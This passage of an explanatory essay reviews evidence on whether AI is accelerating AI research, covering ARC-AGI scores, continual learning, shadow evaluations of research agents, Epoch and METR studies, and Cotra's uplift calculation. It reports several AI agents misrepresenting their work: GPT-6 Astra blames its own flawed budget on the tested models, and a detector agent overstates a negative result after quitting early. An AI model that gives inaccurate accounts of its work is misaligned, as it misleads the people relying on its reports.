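The result doesn't depend on enormous computing resources either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a compressed open model that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. The agent tries a few moves to test an idea about the rules, then saves files recording what it has confirmed, what it has ruled out and any scripts it can reuse. It never trains its weights on the games it is tested on.

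Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the scaffold for Astra's higher score, but the scaffold only preserved reasoning the model had produced. The gap between Astra's higher and lower scores mostly shows how much a model loses when it has to rely on its own notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found the same with the older GPT-5.6, whose scores tripled once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

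The lower scores may be the better guide to how a model would do on research projects that last months, because it can't keep months of raw reasoning in its context and has to depend on summaries. Those scores are rising quickly too, but a game is much shorter than a research project.

Some of the rise may come from training on similar games. The scored games aren't public, but 25 others are, and Sutskever suspects that companies often take inspiration from tests when they choose training tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation plans a successor for early 2027 that will test whether AI can invent new ideas, which is closer to what research requires.

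### How much data models need

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, so each model took in roughly 100,000 times as much language. The comparison is rough, since the models learned about far more subjects and the child also learned from seeing and doing.

Evolution may explain part of the difference. Sutskever thinks it helped people a great deal with vision and movement, and he remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from little data. He concludes that people may have a better learning procedure.

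One known source of waste is the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. In the simplest version, a model may take thousands of steps to solve a problem and learn nothing until it receives one score for the whole attempt. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects that a *value function*, which estimates partway through how well an attempt is going, would make training more efficient.

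The ARC-AGI-3 results instead measure how much experience a model needs for a new task after all its earlier training. On that measure, the best models are already competitive with people. They are inefficient at acquiring the general knowledge they start with, but a company only has to train a model once for all the copies it runs.

Some researchers are also trying to reduce the need for earlier training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles from the first ARC test, which are easy for people. The model solved 44% of them after an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved only 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that another small model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard by December 2026.

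These models are still far behind people, but experiments on data efficiency can evidently be cheap. At 67 cents a run, an automated laboratory could try 10,000 variations on Vakde's method for $6,700.

### Learning without changing the weights

Much of the reply to Sutton depends on what counts as learning. In *in-context learning*, a model picks up a pattern or rule from the text in front of it, called its context, and uses it immediately. Karpathy compares the context to working memory, and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Patel compared the two in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Its weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token of training text, while its working memory takes up 320 kilobytes for each token of context, about 35 million times as much.

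Memory limits this kind of learning. At 320 kilobytes a token, a million tokens of context would fill 320 gigabytes. Newer designs need less, but a model still can't keep adding experience to its context for years. Files can hold much more, as in Frieder's system, but they help only if the model records the right things and finds them again.

Updating the weights after each new experience would avoid this limit, but Javed explains that the simple way to do this damages what the model already knows. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and it happened in SEAL, the system that trains on its own notes, when it learned new passages. Cursor reduces the problem by updating its model on large batches of data from many users. Javed accepts this as a form of continual learning, but considers it inefficient for teaching one copy something specific.

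Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable". In his proposal, each weight would have its own learned step size, which controls how far new data moves it. Most steps would be tiny, so a new example would change only the weights that matter for it. He would also keep adding new, randomly set units, because ordinary training gradually uses up the variety the network starts with. Javed doubts that anyone could add these methods to an existing model, since the network has to learn how to learn from the start of training. Sutton and Javed hope to have the methods working within the next couple of years, and there is no evidence yet that they work in a model as large as today's best.

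Companies can also train a new model on what the old one encountered, so the series keeps learning even though each model stops when it is released. A reader who commented on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* imagines AI agents running this whole process by noticing which skills they lack, building training tasks and retraining the model. Even if they needed 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill, tens of thousands of copies could collect it in parallel. If all their data were useful, 20,000 copies would gather enough in a twentieth of the time a person takes to learn the skill.

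This works for skills that many copies can practise at once. The same reader admits that it wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. AI research includes both kinds of task. Agents can run thousands of small experiments, but even a rich company can afford only a few training runs at the largest scale each year. Extra copies of a slow learner could not easily match a person who learns a lot from each of those runs.

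### Whether poor learners can find a better way to learn

Patel thinks the case for an explosion fails here. Researchers have looked for a human-like learning algorithm for most of a century, and he finds it "super implausible" that AI without a child's ability to learn will discover one.

This argument is weaker than it appears. Evolution doesn't learn from experience as a child does, yet it produced the child's learning procedure. Patel makes a similar point in the Karpathy interview, saying that evolution gave people "the algorithm to find the knowledge". But evolution took billions of years, so the example shows only that a poor learner can produce a better one. It doesn't show how soon AI could do so.

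In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices using 48 scalar multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs when applied recursively. AlphaEvolve used Gemini models, which, like other current models, had fixed weights and needed large amounts of training data. A problem's long resistance to human effort is therefore poor evidence that such models can't help to solve it.

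Patel also points out that AI companies pay to build ordinary office skills into their models, such as making PowerPoint slides. He argues that they wouldn't need to do this if they expected to automate AI research soon. But the companies also have products to sell, and he concedes that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it on the job.

The reader replies to Patel that AI can speed up the ordinary research people already do, so it doesn't need one brilliant insight. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, AI might compress the last 5 to 15 of those years into 1 to 3. That would require a fivefold speed-up, more than the fourfold productivity gain Anthropic's staff reported for themselves.

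Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually and to reach human level 5 to 10 years after the first versions. He doesn't expect the first company to get far ahead, because rivals would copy each advance. That is a good reason, but copying could also speed up the whole field. He said earlier on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if language models reach human-level AI first, the systems they build next will "almost certainly be based on Richard's vision", meaning Sutton's. On that view, the weaknesses of current models affect how an explosion would begin more than whether it could happen.

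An AI with fixed weights can still be part of Good's chain, which only requires each system to build a better successor. Fixed weights do slow the loop down, because some lessons have to wait for the next training run. The need for data is a more serious obstacle where experience is scarce, as it is with the largest training runs.

The dependence on checkable answers could be the hardest to get around. Measuring how well a model learns a job takes much longer than measuring its loss on unseen text. An automated laboratory might compare thousands of learning procedures on puzzles in a week, but testing which one helps an AI become good at a job over six months would take six months, unless someone devised a short test that predicted the result.

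## Controlled tests of AI as an AI researcher

To test whether AI can do research that no program can score, experts can give an agent a research problem and judge the result themselves. Most of the tests below come from people outside the companies that build the leading models. Some measure how well an agent works alone, and others measure how much AI helps a person.

### Two attempts at unpublished papers

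*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called *shadow evaluation*. An AI agent gets the main question of a good paper that is not yet public and works on it without seeing the paper. The paper's authors then review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

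The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One is about whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other is about detecting when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because new data differ from its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for its own computation, extra credits for GPUs and full web access, and could ask AI reviewers to assess its drafts.

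The authors rejected both results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1. The reviewers objected to hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and dense writing. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The detector agent tested six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about this negative result. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that inference "a huge leap". The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

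An AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started again with a different approach.

The agents did much better at other parts of the work. Both authors were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better.

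Two attempts are a small sample, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both in one case out of four. But neither paper came close to acceptance, which is more informative than the number of failures. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find a realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea.

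The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases probably did not determine the outcome, because the agents' own AI reviewer had also rejected the papers.

### Papers that pass peer review

An AI-written paper has passed peer review at a workshop. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes the AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its developers submitted three papers it wrote to a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference. The reviewers did not know which papers came from AI. One of the three scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

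This shows that an automated system can produce a complete paper that experts find acceptable for a workshop. It is weaker evidence that the system reliably does good research, because peer review is partly luck. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, submitting three such papers gives a 49% chance that at least one is accepted.

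The developers of the AI Scientist also built an automated reviewer, which combines five AI reviews into one. They found that its judgments agreed with average human opinion, though the human and AI comparisons used different sets of papers. Even a reviewer that agrees with people on average may miss a particular error. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, points out that it takes different evidence to show that a review is useful to an author than to show that it detects a known error.

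In most of these tests, people choose the research question, but *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) let a coding agent choose its own questions within a given area and produce five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. These ratings are only a rough guide because the study did not compare them with those of human reviewers. The study concludes that such agents most need to improve at asking questions that matter.

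### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and applies the same standards it applies to people. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

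A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job, because the unmet requirements may be the hardest ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Anyone relying on its report would have mistaken a flaw in the set-up for a weakness of the models.

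*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes another round of tests, which Epoch published on 17 November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's capability index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and struggle to identify the main findings.

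If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best public model gained 17 points in under a month, while OpenAI's gained nothing. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. So AI can improve quickly while still completing none of the tested tasks, and tasks may be dropped from the test once AI can do them well. The sample is small, and much of Epoch's work is research about AI rather than developing new models.

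### Whether AI makes programmers faster

An AI that can't finish a project alone may still help a person finish it sooner. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

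The trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, which is a reason for caution about productivity surveys. But its 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and is out of date. METR (2026) followed it with a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (95% interval from 38% less time to 9% more), and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more).

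METR considers even these newer figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Suppose AI makes each of nine ten-hour tasks 4% shorter and cuts a tenth task from 20 hours to two. The total saving is about 20%, but a study that left out the tenth task would measure only 4%.

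In a reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) also estimated a speed-up, of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thinks the real benefit by early 2026 was probably larger than its trial found, but can't say by how much. Neither trial studied AI researchers, who also spend time choosing experiments and waiting for results.

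### The NanoGPT speed contest

Public contests let researchers compare what people and AI agents contribute to the same research problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, anyone can submit a faster way to train a small language model to a fixed loss on a fixed set of chips. METR (2026) classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a person.

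All four AI contributions were real improvements, such as faster low-level code, but METR rated none of them as deep. One agent found that a setting in the program had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. People had contributed some deeper ideas, including Muon, an optimiser that developers of much larger models later adopted. But most recent human records were also fairly shallow, so four AI records are too few to show that agents have worse ideas. METR also doesn't know how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

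METR later estimated that people had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. At a constant rate, the 33-fold speed-up reached by then would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work by one person. An agent that tests ideas quickly could therefore compete with people even if most of its ideas are poor.

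The AI company Prime Intellect tried this in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), using a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimiser and its settings. Agents ran about 10,000 trials in two weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 reduced the number of steps to 2,930, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

Prime Intellect later compared newer models by how far each could get from a baseline of 3,290 steps towards a human record of 2,600:

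| Model | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed in best result | Time taken for best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as either Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the models that failed the shadow evaluations. It also kept improving after the first day, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on their main ideas early. One likely reason is that agents in the contest learn after every run whether they have made progress. Some caution is still needed, because solutions to a popular public contest may be in a model's training data. METR (2026) also warns that reports of AI contributions to such problems are biased towards successes.

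### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can do original work when a computer can check the answer. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

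Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so the result rules out the idea that current AI can only recombine easy ideas or do routine work. It also casts doubt on one explanation of the shadow evaluations, that language models simply lack creativity. Kirgis's co-authors disagreed about whether the cause was poor creativity, poor judgment or sticking to an early conclusion.

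The proof is less informative about the rest of research. People had long ago chosen the problem and agreed that it was important, and Alpöge guided the approach until Claude moved ahead near the end. The work also needed no experiments, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. The detector agent had no such check when it claimed, based on six failed ideas, that no detector could exist.

Strength in mathematics also doesn't guarantee equal strength in engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Even when AI-written code changes pass the tests in a standard software benchmark, maintainers would reject about half of them, according to METR's *Notes*.

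### Whether judgment is the remaining bottleneck

The results suggest that judgment now limits AI research agents more than engineering does. At least when given a good question, the agents have less trouble thinking of ideas than deciding whether an experiment was a fair test, what its result means and when to start again. They also still struggle to choose important questions without help, though the evidence for this comes mostly from AI reviewers.

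Some evidence suggests that the gap is closing. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. The Remote Labor Index measures how often people judge AI's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's, and the best score has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 achieved the top score and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%. The projects include design and architecture, so the results show progress on work that isn't scored automatically, but not on AI research in particular.

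Kirgis and colleagues published in August 2026, and Anthropic had released several stronger models by December, so the newest models may do better in a shadow evaluation than Opus 4.8 did. Outsiders also can't test everything the companies use. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test the company's strongest system. Their result is best read as a lower bound on what the leading companies' own agents could do at the time.

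AI reviewers might help close the gap. If an AI can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, developers could use its judgments as a reward in training. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but note that their AI reviewer saw only bad papers, so its rejections don't show that it can tell good work from bad. Epoch's November test gives a reason for doubt, since models preferred their own output to better work by people. A useful next test would check whether an AI reviewer ranks a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers as experts do.

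Nobody knows how much of AI progress depends on this kind of judgment. In the NanoGPT contest, shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas sped it up by only a further 1.5 times or so. If frontier research is similar, agents could speed it up a great deal while people still make the difficult decisions. But much of the past gain in efficiency came from changes that work best in large training runs, and an agent that drops an idea after one small experiment would probably miss them.

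## Measurements of AI progress inside the leading companies

AI companies can see how their own researchers use the newest systems and how good their unreleased models are. Anthropic and OpenAI published some of this information in 2026. Some of the figures count the work AI does, some estimate how much more people achieve with its help, and some track how quickly the models improve. Counting the lines of code AI writes can't show whether that improvement is speeding up.

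### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, puts the figure at 2.5 times the 2024 level in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026.

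Anthropic also gives every new model the same exercise of making the training code for a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would not speed up nearly as much, but the exercise still allows a fair comparison between models.

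In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways that a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

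Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the person's choice 64% of the time. Opus 4.5 had scored 51% five months earlier. In 127 other moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, following the model every time would improve the decision in about 42% of cases and often make it worse in the rest. The rise from 51% is more informative than the 64% itself, and it suggests that judgment is improving more slowly than the ability to carry out experiments.

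OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were also writing code faster and running more experiments. The company expects overall progress to speed up less than coding and experimentation, because research has many possible bottlenecks and people still decide what to work on and which results to pursue. OpenAI's November follow-up tracks a capability index alongside code and experiments, which gives better evidence of whether the extra activity produces better models.

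### From more code to more research

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. People also use it for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of research, because nobody would have spent four years on them. People also have to review much of the new code, and Anthropic says this review has become a bottleneck.

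Kwa estimated how much research the extra code might represent. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code, AI multiplies their code by eight, and the rest of their work goes no faster. In a standard economic model, their output then rises by

*8^0.5 = 2.8 times*.

The exponent is the share of their time that researchers used to spend on code. This result hardly changes if code and other work substitute for each other somewhat more or less easily than the model assumes. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have had no reason to produce eight times as much code.

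That last step assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. If they write extra code because it has become easy or enjoyable, the amount of code is a poor measure of its value. The result also depends on how verbose the AI's code is. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the formula gives 2.1. Kwa's preferred estimate is about 2.5, though he says some of his colleagues disagree.

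Research also needs compute, so its speed rises more slowly than researchers' productivity. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed rises with labour to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed requires researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. Research might therefore less than double in speed even if the amount of code written increases eightfold.

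Surveys give higher figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* equates a literal fourfold gain with having every employee think, write and hold meetings four times as fast without AI. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

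One reason for the gap is that people can do a task faster without producing much more of value. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported that AI made them three times as fast at the median, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's earlier trial with programmers showed that people can think AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse.

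### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

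METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for METR's choices in analysing them. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

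When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considers two explanations possible. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case comparing them with its rivals' models could be misleading. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right, so further gains are hard to measure.

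Progress could have sped up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would contribute about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without that contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls its 80% guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a part in the initial speed-up in late 2025.

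Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that the redactions protected information that could help its competitors. That reason is plausible, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment for the finding that matters most to the intelligence explosion argument.

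METR also disclosed some limits on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. None of this suggests that METR inflated the estimate, and its published range includes a modest effect.

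The assessment describes people working faster with AI, but Anthropic still needs them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is useful evidence against an immediate limit, but Anthropic redacted the supporting details.

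Anthropic's estimates had also been rising. In April 2026 it said AI's effect was "well short" of a sustained doubling of its progress. In an August document, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

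The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### Cotra's calculation

If AI doubles the pace of progress, how much must it speed up the researchers? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches an answer of perhaps tenfold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The calculation has three steps:

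1. *From overall progress to better algorithms.* Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must contribute three times as much as before to double the total. If they used to contribute two thirds, they must contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of two to three.
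2. *From algorithms to labour.* Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research effort rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times as much effort then requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. *From the start of the speed-up to today.* Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary uplift is about tenfold.

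Tenfold uplift here means researchers would do everything ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate with each other.

Kwa's much lower figure of 3.5 is the uplift needed to double the total research input from labour and compute. Cotra instead estimates the uplift needed to double the improvement in models, including the part that comes from larger training runs, and allows for ideas getting harder to find. With Kwa's exponent of 0.55, a tenfold uplift makes total research input about 3.5 times as large.

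The result depends heavily on how large the acceleration is and how much labour matters. The table covers only the first two steps and assumes that algorithms previously provided half of all progress. The middle row uses only the part of the 1.9-fold pace that METR attributes to AI.

| Overall pace compared with before | Uplift if labour's exponent is 0.55 | Uplift if it is 0.5 | Uplift if it is one third |
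|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.7 times | 4.9 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2 times | 7.4 | 9 | 27 |

If the figure for all developers is more accurate, a threefold uplift would be enough, which is not far above what Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code. If labour matters less than Cotra assumes, the required uplift would be so large that it is hard to believe.

The third step is even more sensitive. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year and now improves at 2.5 times that pace. Suppose also that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last, which is roughly what Cunningham and colleagues assumed. The uplift would then have to be about sixfold at the start, 14-fold after three months and 32-fold after six. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable guess only if AI began driving most of the speed-up recently, or if the effort needed for each doubling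 grows more slowly than this.

Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But these reports have the same weakness as the March poll. In METR's survey, respondents gave higher figures for speed than for value. If Anthropic's staff overstate their productivity by the same proportion, the real figure would be between about 6 and 8 times.

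The calculation also assumes that AI labour caused the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but some of the speed-up that Cotra attributes to AI labour could have come from Anthropic giving researchers more chips for experiments or finding an unusually productive line of work.

A tenfold uplift supports the intelligence explosion argument less than it appears to. It would mean that AI adds a huge amount of research labour but only doubles the pace of progress. This fits Naam's claim that gains in the work AI does lead to smaller gains in the models themselves. Under Cotra's assumptions, AI could keep becoming more useful while the pace of progress stayed constant.

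But if METR is right about the cause, the assessment weakens the most pessimistic view of compute bottlenecks. If each idea needed a fixed amount of experiment compute and researchers had already been short of it, faster researchers could not have doubled the pace of progress.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Capability indexes depend on which benchmarks they include. A company can instead give all its models the same unseen text and measure their loss, which can't saturate until a model predicts the text as well as possible. OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of such measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that the industry needed shared safety measures urgently enough to justify giving competitors this information.

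In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

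This change is large, but few of the 13 models came after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The test text is also all code from one company. If newer models trained on more code like this, their loss would fall more on this sample than on other text.

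In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the AI forum user gw offers a simpler explanation than AI-driven research. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the human research it had saved up, and then used compute it previously couldn't use well. Outside estimates suggest the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time to scale up further before its autumn models.

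By a rough calculation, this could account for the whole change. The loss fell by 0.022 a year in the three and a quarter years before the break, or about 0.07 in total. If pretraining stood still for two of those years, all of that progress came in the other year and a quarter, at 0.057 a year. Releasing two years of saved-up progress along with nine months of normal progress would then lower the loss by 0.16, more than the roughly 0.12 it fell in nine months at 0.156 a year.

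The calculation assumes that saved-up ideas work as well together as they would have one at a time. AI may also have contributed by helping OpenAI fix its problems. But a backlog of ideas could explain the break without AI-driven research. In 2027, the loss should soon return to a slower decline if the cause was a backlog, which will run out, but it should keep falling quickly if AI is speeding up research.

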